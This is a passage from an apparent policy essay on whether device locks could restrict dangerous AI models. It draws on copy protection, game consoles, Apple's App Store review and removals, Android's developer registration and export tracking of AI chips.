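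Companies instead build what Doctorow called a "computer with spyware". The owner would delete the added software if they could, so it has to hide or resist removal. He saw the Sony rootkit as the natural result and said that copy protection "always converges on malware".

Each failure then leads to another rule. A company that encrypts a film has to hide the key inside the player. Some owners will find it, so the company needs a way to stop them from sharing the film, the key or the method. The international treaty behind section 1201 turned these needs into law. When copying continues, supporters of the rules can say they didn't go far enough.

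Doctorow predicted that software-controlled radios, 3D printers and gene sequencers would lead interests much more powerful than the copyright industry to demand restrictions on computers too. He conceded that some programs would alarm even him, but thought banning them would be "wholly ineffective".

The first step of this argument is sound, for the reasons that Turing and Rice gave, but the step from locks to malware is too broad. Sony had to hide its software because it was installing it on computers that their owners fully controlled. A console maker builds in the lock before selling the console, so it doesn't need to hide the lock, although the owner still can't remove it. Owners can even turn some locks off. Doctorow mentioned fears about a new check that lets a PC start only approved operating systems, but on most PCs the owner can disable it. An AI restriction couldn't offer that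 choice, because the people it was meant to stop would turn it off.

### Zittrain's case for open machines

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, defended open computers on different grounds in *The Future of the Internet – And How to Stop It* (2008). He called a technology "generative" if outsiders can use it, without permission, to make things its designers never foresaw. Apple released the Apple II in 1977 without knowing what people would do with it. In 1979 two outside programmers produced VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, and businesses began buying Apple IIs just to run it. If every program had needed Apple's approval, someone at the company would have had to see the value of a spreadsheet in advance. Nobody can count the programs that a lock prevents, so this harm is easy to overlook.

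Zittrain conceded that a computer open to new software, such as a spreadsheet, is also open to viruses. He expected people to grow tired of attacks and choose, without any law requiring it, to move to what he called "tethered appliances", devices that the maker controls and can alter remotely. If AI-assisted attacks keep increasing, more people may make that choice.

Zittrain also warned that a company able to change a device remotely can be ordered to do so. In 2006 a federal court in Texas ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes, though an appeals court put the order on hold. One of Zittrain's remedies was to divide a PC into a secure zone for important data and an open zone for experiments. This would protect owners from bad software, but it would do little to stop an owner who wants to harm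 other people, because they could run a dangerous model in the open zone.

### Locks that held

Doctorow's prediction that bans would be ineffective fits films well. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and the studios couldn't change the lock on discs they had already sold. A film also has to be unlocked only once, because everyone else can then copy the unlocked file.

Locks on game consoles have worked much better. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and for more than a decade nobody published a practical way to play pirated games on it. Breaking the lock on one console doesn't unlock others, and the maker can fix many flaws with an update or ban modified consoles from online play. Most iPhone owners never bypass Apple's lock either.

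Part of the success came from giving skilled people less reason to attack. Sony's PlayStation 3 let owners install the Linux operating system, and it went largely unbroken for over three years. Sony removed that option in 2010. By the end of the year, hackers had shown that Sony reused a number that should have been random each time it signed code, which let them calculate the company's secret key. Microsoft also let Xbox One owners run their own programs, in a separate developer mode.

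The attacker's budget also matters. In a 2019 talk, the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen said that the Xbox One's designers aimed to stop physical attacks that cost less than about ten games, or $600. That limit is sensible when the attacker wants free games, but someone who needed a forbidden AI model for a serious crime might spend far more.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public, just as a studio can't recall a film once its copy protection is broken. The only way left to restrict the model's use is to lock devices, and the evidence from game consoles suggests that locks could restrain most owners of new machines for years. But the PCs that people already own are open, unlike consoles, which were locked from the start.

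Restraining most owners is enough to protect game sales. A catastrophic risk is harder to reduce, as Bostrom's calculation showed. On the same assumptions, a lock that stopped 99 percent of would-be attackers, and so cut their number by two powers of ten, would reduce the risk by a third to two thirds. That is a large benefit and a reason not to dismiss imperfect locks. However, a lock that stops 99 percent of owners will stop a smaller share of attackers, who have the strongest reason to break it. If one of them publishes an easy way to break it, the benefit could disappear within days.

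Clipper's failure in the market is a weaker precedent, although Nvidia has cited the chip in arguing against remote controls in its own products. Clipper lost to software that did the same job almost for free. No free software can replace a data center full of AI chips, and few companies make them, so buyers might have to accept a control they disliked. Clipper's technical failure is more relevant. Its designers worked in secret, and one outsider with a borrowed card found that its central safeguard depended on a 16-bit number. A similar mistake in an AI chip's hardware could be permanent. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the startup code of every iPhone from the 4s to the X, and Apple couldn't fix the phones it had already sold.

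## Apple's App Store: one company decides what a phone may run

The iPhone is locked like a game console, but people use it for almost everything. Apple opened the App Store in 2008 and did not design its controls with AI catastrophe in mind. But iPhones already have much of what a government would need to stop people from running certain AI models on them.

### How an iPhone decides what to run

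The first control is code signing, which means that the core of the operating system runs only programs signed with a certificate that Apple issued. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate. The phone keeps checking signatures while an app runs, so the app can't change its own code after it starts.

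The second is sandboxing. The operating system confines each app to its own storage, and an app can't read the owner's photos or location unless the owner allows it. A malicious flashlight app therefore can't open a banking app's files.

The next step is app review, for which developers send Apple a finished program, usually without its source code. Software scans the program and a person tries it out. In 2021 Apple said that 500 reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week. That is 40 per reviewer each working day, or about 12 minutes for each submission.

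A reviewer can judge an app only as it is at the time of review, so a developer could win approval for a harmless app and add malware later. To prevent this, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbid apps to download or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality". Under an early, stricter version of the rules, Apple rejected any app that downloaded code "in any way or form". The current rule, 2.5.2, makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, provided users can see and edit all the code.

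This rule also stops an owner from using an iPhone as a fully general-purpose computer. In June 2024 Apple cited the rule against UTM SE, an emulator that lets an iPhone run PC software, but approved the app a month later. UTM SE can run almost any old PC program, but slowly, because Apple doesn't let it use the fast method of translating code that Safari uses.

The last control is remote removal. Taking an app out of the store stops new downloads but usually leaves installed copies working. Apple can go further and revoke a developer's certificate. Facebook had used a certificate meant for employees' apps to distribute a program that monitored the phones of paid volunteers, some of them teenagers. Apple revoked the certificate in January 2019, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working the same day.

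Most of these protections don't require a single store. The operating system can check signatures, confine apps and honor revocations wherever an app came from. Review can also be separate from the store. In the European Union, developers may distribute iPhone apps through other stores or their own websites, but Apple still examines each app in a process called notarization. Apple's guidelines mark which rules apply to notarization, and so which ones it considers necessary for any iPhone app. These include the ban on downloading new code and the rules against hidden features and physical harm. Apple enforces the ban on pornography and the rules on payment only in its own store.

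### What review catches and what it misses

Apple argues that controlling which apps are available keeps owners from installing malicious ones. Its *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* contrasts the iPhone with other mobile platforms, which let users install unsigned apps from websites. Apple checks developers' identities to deter criminals and reviews apps to catch those who aren't deterred. Apple says it rejected about 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions in 2024, though many rejections are for bugs or missing information.

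Outside experts agree that the system makes malware harder to spread. The *iOS Hacker's Handbook*, a 2012 book by security researchers, called malware "a much more real threat" on Android, where any developer could sign an app without Apple-style approval. Apple has cited reports in which the network company Nokia found 15 to 47 times as many malware infections on Android devices as on iPhones. That comparison can't isolate the store's effect, because the two systems also differed in other ways, such as how fast phones received security updates.

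Charlie Miller, who co-wrote the book, had already shown how Apple's review could fail. In 2011 he got a stock-price app into the App Store that could fetch and run unsigned code from his own server. Apple had made an exception to code signing for its web browser, and he exploited a flaw in that exception. Apple removed the app and expelled him from its developer program.

A much larger failure came in 2015, when attackers put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers who used them unknowingly built malicious code into their own apps, signed the apps with genuine certificates and sent them to Apple, which approved them. Checking the developers' identities didn't help, because the developers were honest. Emails made public in a later lawsuit showed that about 128 million people had downloaded more than 2,500 infected apps.

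Some of the most dangerous iPhone attacks bypass the App Store. In 2021 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found an attack by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group that took over an iPhone through a message its owner never had to open. A file in the message exploited a flaw in the phone's image software. Google's researchers found that the attackers had combined more than 70,000 image-decoding operations into a small virtual computer, which ran the next stage of the attack. Unapproved code was therefore running inside software Apple had approved. Apple fixed the flaw by updating the operating system.

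The emails became public through *Epic v. Apple*, a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, filed in 2020 after Apple removed the game for taking payments directly. At the 2021 trial, Epic presented expert testimony that the operating system provides most of the iPhone's protection. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that malware on the Mac, where owners can install programs from anywhere, had reached an unacceptable level. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave his testimony little weight because he hadn't expressed that view before trial. She also suggested that he was stretching the truth.

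She nevertheless found that Apple's control of distribution improves security to some extent. Human reviewers can recognize a scam or an app that imitates a bank, which an operating system can't detect if the program follows its rules. She also thought Apple could get similar results by reviewing apps and letting people get them elsewhere. This didn't win Epic the case, because an appeals court held in 2023 that Epic hadn't shown such an arrangement would work as well without costing Apple much more. For one thing, Epic hadn't explained how Apple would be paid for the reviews.

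### Grok, "nudify" apps and software that writes software

The App Store's most public test over AI began in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators told the two companies to remove the X and Grok apps in a letter published on January 9. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes the senators' argument that inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

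Apple removed neither app and made no public comment. In April, NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators, which gave its account. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple had found that both apps violated its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected the first fix for Grok as too weak, threatened to remove the app, and approved a later version. Sexualized images on X appeared to have decreased significantly, but NBC found that some users could still make them by changing their prompts.

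The threat seems to have had some effect on Grok, but how much is hard to know because regulators in several countries were pressing X at the same time, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The case also revived an old suspicion, described in Heise's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*, that Apple treats large companies more gently than small ones. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that in November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok, over its handling of such images.

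Smaller developers sold apps made for the same purpose. "Nudify" apps use AI to undress people in photographs, and Apple's rules already prohibited them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found dozens in each company's store. In April its parent organization, Campaign for Accountability, announced in *TTP Report* (2026) that the stores' search suggestions and advertising were leading users to them. 404 Media reported that ads for such apps were the top result in three App Store searches. Apple sells those ads itself. In July San Francisco's city attorney identified eight more cases in the App Store, according to PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*, and Apple removed several apps.

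In October Apple added a rule against apps that hide their real purpose until after approval (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Two weeks later the research group AI Forensics showed how apps do this. One app on Google's store offered hairstyles to anyone who installed it in the usual way, but people who arrived through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could instead see a web page, loaded inside the app, for making sexual images (林, 2026, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*).

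AI Forensics traced 444 related apps, of which 21 were still in the App Store on September 11. Apple removed 19 apps after the magazine Wired gave it the web addresses involved. Apple said the apps had followed the rules during review and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps loaded. Code signing and rule 2.5.2 do little to prevent this, because the program on the phone can stay the same. Most AI apps send requests to a server, so their developers can change what the apps do just as easily.

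The rule has caused more trouble for apps that write software. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode, which turn a user's plain-language description into a working program. Apple said it had no rule against such tools but that some of their features ran code that changed what an app did. Replit expected approval if it displayed each new program in an outside browser rather than inside the app, though the program would still run on the same phone. Apple's reviewers indicated that Vibecode would probably be approved if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. Apple offers its own tool, Xcode, for making such software.

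China has used the App Store to enforce a licensing rule for AI. In August 2023, shortly before new regulations on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that the apps lacked the necessary permits. The apps had passed Apple's review, but Chinese iPhone owners could no longer download them.

Apple hasn't used the App Store to keep open-weight models off phones. Several apps in the store download such models and run them offline. Signing rules don't prevent this, because a phone treats a model's weights as data, like a photograph. Apple could forbid those apps by adding a paragraph to its guidelines, without any new legislation.

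### The same harm through a browser

Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". People who want to misuse AI can use the web too. If Apple had removed Grok from the App Store, iPhone owners could still have used it on its website. Browsers can also run small AI models on the phone itself, since a web page can send calculations to the graphics chip. Apple could prevent this only by filtering the web or weakening the browser for everyone.

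Removing an app can still reduce harm, because it takes away a convenient way to pay and stops the store from recommending the app to people who might never have looked for a website. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, puts downloads of just 38 nudify apps on the two stores at 483 million. Each casual user who gives up may mean one fewer victim, so halving the number of users could roughly halve the harm. Bostrom's calculation gives a very different result for a pathogen, because one determined person may be enough to cause the harm, and that person can open a browser or buy a laptop.

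### Commissions and competing products

Apple also earns money from being the only store. Its standard commission on digital purchases is 30 percent, or 15 percent for developers who earn less than $1 million a year. In June 2026 Apple said a study showed that the App Store had facilitated $1.4 trillion in sales in 2025, more than 90 percent of them free of commission. Apple takes no commission on physical goods and services, such as groceries and taxi rides, because apps that sell them have to use other payment methods. The rest could still be as much as $140 billion in sales, and a 30 percent commission on that would be $42 billion.

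Gonzalez Rogers found that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75 percent, but she ruled that Epic hadn't proved an illegal monopoly under federal law. She ordered Apple, under California law, to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on those outside purchases. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on them. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said Apple could seek a smaller fee. In a separate case, a British tribunal ruled in October 2025 that Apple had abused its dominant position by charging excessive commissions, and put damages at up to £1.5 billion.

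Apple's own products compete with many of the apps it reviews. The best-known example is Spotify's complaint about Apple Music. Apple took a share of music subscriptions bought inside apps and barred Spotify from telling iPhone users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for that ban in March 2024. The dispute over coding apps raises the same problem and is closer to AI safety. Apple has a plausible security reason to stop an app from running new code, but it also has a commercial reason to want customers to use Xcode, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason Apple acted on in a given case.

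### Europe's alternative stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. The law lets Apple take measures to protect the integrity of the device, but Apple has to show that they are "strictly necessary and proportionate."

Apple opened the iPhone reluctantly. Along with notarization, it introduced a fee of €0.50 a year for each installation of an app beyond the first million. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million because it still restricted developers from telling customers about cheaper offers. Apple appealed, revised its fees and, in September 2025, called on the EU to repeal the Act. It argued that other app stores expose people to scams and harmful apps, and that the law had forced it to delay features in Europe, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac.

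Other countries have followed Europe. Japan began requiring Apple to allow alternative app stores in December 2025, and Apple agreed to allow them in Brazil in a settlement with the country's competition authority the same month. Apple's guidelines had named only the EU and Japan, but in June 2026 Apple changed the wording to "some markets and certain platforms", as ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) records.

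The best-known complaint about Europe's new app stores is that they carry content Apple doesn't allow in its own. In February 2025 one of them, AltStore PAL, began offering a pornography app called Hot Tub. Apple said such apps endangered children and undermined trust in the iPhone. However, Apple had notarized Hot Tub, because notarization doesn't cover pornography. iPhone users could also already view the same material in any browser.

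This is weak evidence that alternative stores are safe. They have attracted few customers, and Setapp Mobile, one of the first, closed in February 2026. Criminals have little reason to attack stores with so few users. Europe also hasn't tested completely unreviewed software on iPhones, because Apple still checks and signs every app. Europe's experience does show that a phone can keep its sandbox, its signatures and a basic review while its owner installs apps from other stores.

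### Removals under government pressure

A government that wants an app to disappear from iPhones has to persuade only Apple. Zittrain's warning about devices that makers can alter remotely also applies to app stores. China has provided the most examples. In 2017 Apple removed 674 VPN apps, which let people get around internet censorship, from its Chinese store. It said the apps didn't comply with a Chinese law requiring VPN providers to have a license. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the company would rather not remove apps but follows the law wherever it does business.

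Apple cited public safety more than legal compliance when it removed HKmap.live, an app that used reports from the public to show the locations of police and clashes during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it, then removed it in October, a day after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper attacked the company for carrying it. Apple said people had used the app to ambush police officers and to rob residents where no police were present. Charles Mok, a Hong Kong legislator, disputed this and pointed out that the reports also helped bystanders avoid danger. The map stayed available as a website.

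In October 2025, Apple removed a similar app in the United States called ICEBlock, which let people report nearby sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded the removal because the app put agents at risk. Apple also removed other apps like it, citing information from law enforcement about "safety risks". Joshua Aaron, ICEBlock's developer, compared it to traffic apps that let drivers warn one another about speed traps, which Apple allows. He sued federal officials that December, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by pressuring Apple to suppress lawful speech.

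ICEBlock had more than a million users, by Aaron's count, and no Android version. Existing users could keep the app, but new ones had no ordinary way to get it. The senators who wrote about Grok said Apple had acted quickly against apps that reported lawful observations of immigration agents but had left Grok in the store while it produced images that were probably illegal.

Requests to remove apps come from both parties and from more than one kind of government. *Senator Schmitt, Colleagues Call on Apple, Google to Remove Chinese-Owned VPNs* (2025), from Schmitt's office, reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the two companies in July 2025 to remove VPN apps with ties to the Chinese military. The senators worried that the apps could expose Americans' private data to the Chinese government. That is a better reason than censorship, but Apple would use the same power to remove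 the apps.

Alternative stores weaken this power but don't end it, because their apps still need Apple's notarization. AltStore PAL, which Apple doesn't own, offered the file-sharing app iTorrent to Europeans until 2025, when Apple withdrew the app's notarization. Apple said it had to comply with government sanctions rules.

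## Android's developer registration: identity checks for anyone who distributes an app

Android has always given phone owners more choice than the iPhone. Owners can install apps from other stores or directly from a website, and the developers of those apps haven't had to identify themselves. Google is now ending that anonymity for most purposes. Owners can still install apps from anywhere, but either the developer has to register with Google or the owner has to go through a deliberately slow procedure.

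Frey (2025), a Google vice president, announced the rule on August 25, 2025, in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*. It covers certified devices, which come with Google's own apps and services. Frey compared it to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google would verify developers' identities but wouldn't review their apps, whereas Apple does both.

The rule targets a common kind of fraud in which a scammer phones someone, creates a sense of urgency and talks them into installing an app that drains their bank account. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, automated systems catch many of these apps, but the scammers quickly replace them with new anonymous ones. Frey quoted support from Brazil's banking federation, from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, and from an industry group, the Developers Alliance. Indonesia's communications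 ministry praised a "balanced approach". All of these supporters commented before Google had worked out most of the exceptions.

Google first planned to apply the rule to every app in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. In a June post, *Android developer verification building a safer ecosystem together* (2026), it narrowed the first phase to seven app stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Transsion. Checks in those stores began on September 30. Apps from websites and other stores are exempt for now. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores, and Google plans to extend it to all installation sources "over several months" (quoted in Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

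### What a developer has to hand over

A developer who wants to distribute an app without limits needs a full account, which has a one-time fee of $25. Google asks for a legal name, an address, an email address, a phone number and, in some cases, a government ID, according to *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* from It's FOSS. An organization also needs a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that is free but can take four weeks to arrive.

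The developer then registers each app. Every Android app has a package name, such as org.example.notes, and its developer signs it with a private cryptographic key. Android already used the key to check that an update came from the same source as the original app, but anyone could create a key without telling Google. Under the new rule, as Google's *Android developer verification* explains, the developer uploads a copy of the app signed with the key. This proves that the developer holds the key without revealing it, and Google can then connect the package name and the key to a person or company.

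When someone installs an app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. Google began adding this service to most Android devices in 2026, and the rule covers versions as old as Android 7, released in 2016. If Google finds a malicious app, it can look up the same developer's other apps, and the developer needs a new identity to start again. But an honest developer who has lost an app's signing key can't register the app, and one whose package name is already in use may have to choose another or ask Google for a further review.

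### What people can install without registration

Students and hobbyists can open a free limited account with only an email address. They can share an app with up to a set number of devices, and each recipient has to accept an invitation. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has raised the limit from 20 devices to 50.

Developers who don't want any account can still distribute an app to as many people as they like, outside the stores that require verification. But each recipient first has to complete what Google calls the advanced flow:

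1. Turn on the phone's developer options and the setting that allows apps from unverified developers.
2. Confirm that nobody is coaching them, and enter the phone's PIN or other credentials.
3. Restart the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer might be using.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting, confirm again, and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Owners who choose the indefinite option do this once per phone. They still see a warning with each app, but can tap past it. Google blocks updates to unregistered apps whenever the setting is off, so for owners who choose seven days, those updates will fail afterward.

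Anyone with a computer can avoid the wait by using Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a free developer tool that installs apps on a connected phone without registration. Employers can also put unregistered apps on phones they manage. Phones without Google's services aren't affected, as *Developer Verification* (Johnson, 2026) explains for LineageOS, a free version of Android that volunteers maintain.

Some of the rule's opponents overstate it by describing it as a total ban. The rollout will be worldwide, but the rule doesn't cover phones without Google's services, and owners can opt out through the advanced flow. Keep Android Open, a campaign against registration, warns on its home page that the block will cover "every app and every device, worldwide, with no opt-out", though the same page goes on to describe the flow. The campaign also objects that the flow exists only as a blog post and mockups,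 but Google has since released it. Google's published rules block unregistered apps from being installed or updated, but don't provide for removing apps that people already have. It's FOSS nevertheless predicted that unregistered apps would "simply stop working", and Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) warns that the rule could delete apps from people's phones.

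The campaign makes a stronger argument about how long the exceptions will last. Google delivers the advanced flow through its own services, not through the Android operating system, so Keep Android Open warns that Google could tighten or remove it without a system update or the owner's consent. Google has promised to keep sideloading, but the design does not require it to.

### Fifty times more malware

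Google's main statistical evidence is one sentence in Frey's announcement. Frey wrote that Google's own recent analysis had found "over 50 times more malware" among apps sideloaded from the internet than among those on Google Play, but she gave no totals, dates or method. Seven months later, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times, again without the underlying numbers.

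It isn't clear what Google counted. It's FOSS took the figure to mean that an app from the internet is 50 times as likely to contain malware, but "50 times more malware" could also be a total. If Play had ten times as many installations as all other sources, 50 times as much malware outside it would make each outside installation 500 times as likely to be malware. Or Google may have counted distinct malicious apps, in which case a thousand fakes that nobody installed would add more to the count than one app that infected a million phones. The increase from 50 to 90 is also ambiguous, because the ratio rises if malware increases outside Play or if Google removes more of it from Play.

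The choice of what to count can greatly affect the measured risk. Google's Android security review for 2018 counted affected devices, and devices that installed apps from outside Play were eight times as likely to have a harmful app.

Independent research supports the general direction of Google's claim. *ModZoo* (2024) found that modded apps were ten times as likely as the official versions to be marked as malicious. Modded apps are altered copies of official apps, often with paid features unlocked. *App-solutely Modded*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives a ratio of 33 for modded iPhone apps. Pirated software is especially risky, however, so neither ratio applies to sideloading in general.

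Even a correct ratio doesn't give a user's actual risk, which also depends on how common malware is on Play. The numbers in this table are invented, and both cases have a ratio of exactly 50.

| Invented case | Malicious installations on Play | Malicious installations elsewhere | Chance that at least one of ten sideloaded apps is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware is very rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000 |
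| Malware is more common | 1 in 10,000 | 50 in 10,000 | 4.9 percent, or about 1 in 20 |

The last column is 1 − (1 − r)^10, where r is the share of sideloaded installations that are malicious. Most people could reasonably ignore the danger in the first case, but a government would have good reason to act in the second.

An average can also hide large differences between sources. In the second case, five of the 1,000 sideloaded installations are malicious, which is 50 times Play's rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 come from a careful store exactly as safe as Play, and the other 100 come from links in scam messages. The store's 900 would include 0.09 malicious installations on average, leaving 4.91 among the other 100. Someone who uses only the store would then face the same risk as a Play customer, while someone who follows the links would face almost 500 times that risk.

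The figure is even weaker evidence on whether registration would help. Google scans and reviews the apps on Play as well as checking who made them, and the new rule extends only the identity check. A comparison of malware on Play before and after 2023, when Google introduced identity checks there, would be more informative. Frey wrote that Google had "seen firsthand how helpful developer identification is", but she gave no figures.

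### Developers who can't give their names

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects most strongly to the loss of anonymity. It gives the example of someone who writes a VPN app for dissidents in a country that prosecutes people for distributing such tools. That developer would have to trust Google not to give their name to the government. The EFF has the same worry about Americans who write apps for reporting misconduct by immigration agents. Once Google has a database of developers, governments and private parties will try to access it.

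Google replies that it will protect the data and that developers who want to stay unverified have other options. In *Understanding Android developer verification*, it promises to keep its existing "rigorous legal process" for government requests. But Google sometimes hands over data under that process, and it couldn't be made to disclose a name it had never collected. The alternatives also reach fewer people. A limited account is too small for a VPN with thousands of users, and the advanced flow makes every user wait a day for an app they may need urgently.

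American sanctions also prevent developers in some countries from verifying their identities, because Google can't legally do business with them. Google won't run the checks on phones located in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so a developer in Iran can still distribute an app to people there. Iranians abroad would need the advanced flow or a computer to install the same app.

### Volunteer projects and F-Droid

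F-Droid is a nonprofit store for free and open-source Android apps. It reviews source code that developers have published, compiles the app and often signs it with its own key. Registration doesn't fit this arrangement well. According to It's FOSS, F-Droid doesn't want to make volunteers identify themselves to Google, and it doesn't want to register the apps itself because that would give it a kind of exclusive ownership of other people's work.

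Google offers a partial solution by letting a developer register several keys for one package name. A developer could in theory add F-Droid's key alongside their own, and Google has published a guide for apps in open-source stores. But the developer still has to register. Some will refuse on principle, and others have lost interest in an app that people still use.

In September 2025 F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project and similar ones "as we know them today", in a statement that OSnews quotes. It expected its users to have no way to install or update apps, but Google has since announced the advanced flow, which gives them one. The greater danger now is probably a slow loss of newcomers, who would have to wait a day before installing their first unregistered app.

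F-Droid remains active despite the registration rule. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid has completely rewritten its app to make it easier to maintain. *Android Developer Vindication* (F-Droid, 2026), a regular news post from July, lists 72 newly added apps. But the rule hasn't yet applied to F-Droid anywhere, so this activity doesn't show that the project can continue under it.

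### One company's power to refuse

More than 50 organizations, including the EFF, the Tor Project, the Chaos Computer Club and the email company Proton, have signed an open letter to Google dated February 24, 2026. The letter, Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), argues that Google is extending its authority to distribution channels where it has no legitimate role, such as a developer's own website. The signatories fear that one decision at Google could block a developer's apps everywhere, with little chance of appeal. They also point out that Google would learn what its competitors are building and how they plan to distribute it.

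Google stresses that it checks developers' identities, not the content of their apps. But the system can deter repeat offenders only if Google blocks apps from developers it has caught. Google can already block apps through Play Protect, its malware scanner, but device owners can switch that off. They can also get around the registration check, though less easily. A government can pressure a company that can block apps to do so for political reasons, even if the company never wanted to, as Apple's app removals in China and the United States showed.

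The letter goes too far when it calls Android's existing safeguards sufficient, since people still lose money to malicious apps. LineageOS takes a more careful position. Johnson, quoted in Holwerda (2026), *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*, writes that fraud can be a real problem while restricting developers is "a convenient side effect" of this solution. He doesn't claim to know Google's reasons.

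As a narrower measure, Google could have required the restart and the 24-hour wait from anyone turning on sideloading for the first time, without registering any developers. That would give frightened victims the same time to think. But it would also delay people who want an app from a reputable company's website, and it wouldn't stop a known criminal from coming back under another name. Google would need to show that avoiding these drawbacks justifies a worldwide register, and its published figures don't cover either one.

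### Results from the first two months

Google has so far reported how many apps are registered, but not whether registration has reduced fraud. Pogorelec writes that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99 percent of Android installations worldwide. Most of those installations probably come from Play, where developers already had to identify themselves. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of installations came from outside Play, unregistered apps could account for up to a fifth of those.

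The first phase can't settle whether the checks reduce malware either, because it covers only the seven participating stores and leaves out direct downloads from websites, a main route for the fraud Google describes. If fraud fell in Brazil or Thailand this autumn, the checks probably wouldn't be the cause. Better evidence should be available later in 2027, once the rule covers every source, if Google or the banks publish losses from before and after.

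In an Android Authority poll, 82 percent of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The respondents were readers of a site about Android who chose to answer, so they are more likely than most people to sideload apps.

### What registration would do about AI misuse

Google hasn't presented registration as an AI safety measure, but it could help against malicious apps, which AI is making easier to write. Blocking these apps one at a time becomes less effective when a gang can replace each one within hours, but a verified identity is harder to replace. As a hypothetical example, if a stolen identity costs $200, a gang would lose money on every fake banking app that earned $150 before Google blocked it, but would buy another identity if each app earned $5,000.

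Nobody has published good figures for either amount. Keep Android Open points out that malware authors can register like anyone else, and criminal gangs already recruit people to open bank accounts for stolen money. They could recruit people to open developer accounts too. AI also makes documents easier to forge. Registration should therefore be most effective against criminals who depend on large numbers of short-lived, low-profit apps.

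Verifying a developer's identity also doesn't guarantee that their app is acceptable. Google Play had been checking identities for more than two years when researchers found "nudify" apps there in January 2026. Google could remove those apps only after someone noticed what they did.

Registration does very little to stop a phone's owner who wants to cause harm. The coaching question, the restart and the wait protect owners from someone manipulating them. A person who wants to run a dangerous open-weight model can answer the question honestly and wait until the next day, or use ADB to skip the wait. They may not need an unregistered app, because an honest, registered developer can publish a program that runs whatever model its user loads.

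For registration to block such models, Google would have to judge what apps do and refuse those that can load any model. It would also have to close the advanced flow and restrict ADB, which Android developers use every day. Google would then control which apps people could install on Android, but someone with a dangerous model could still run it on a laptop.

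## Tracking AI chips and checking who uses them

The United States is moving toward tracking where exported AI chips are and which companies use them, much as Android's registration rule identifies the people who distribute software. It mainly wants to keep advanced computing away from China. AI safety researchers are interested in the same tools because a government that knows where the large clusters are has a better idea of who could train a frontier model.

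### The smuggling problem

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers evade the rules. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, then disappears. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000. It cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has far too few resources to follow every shipment.

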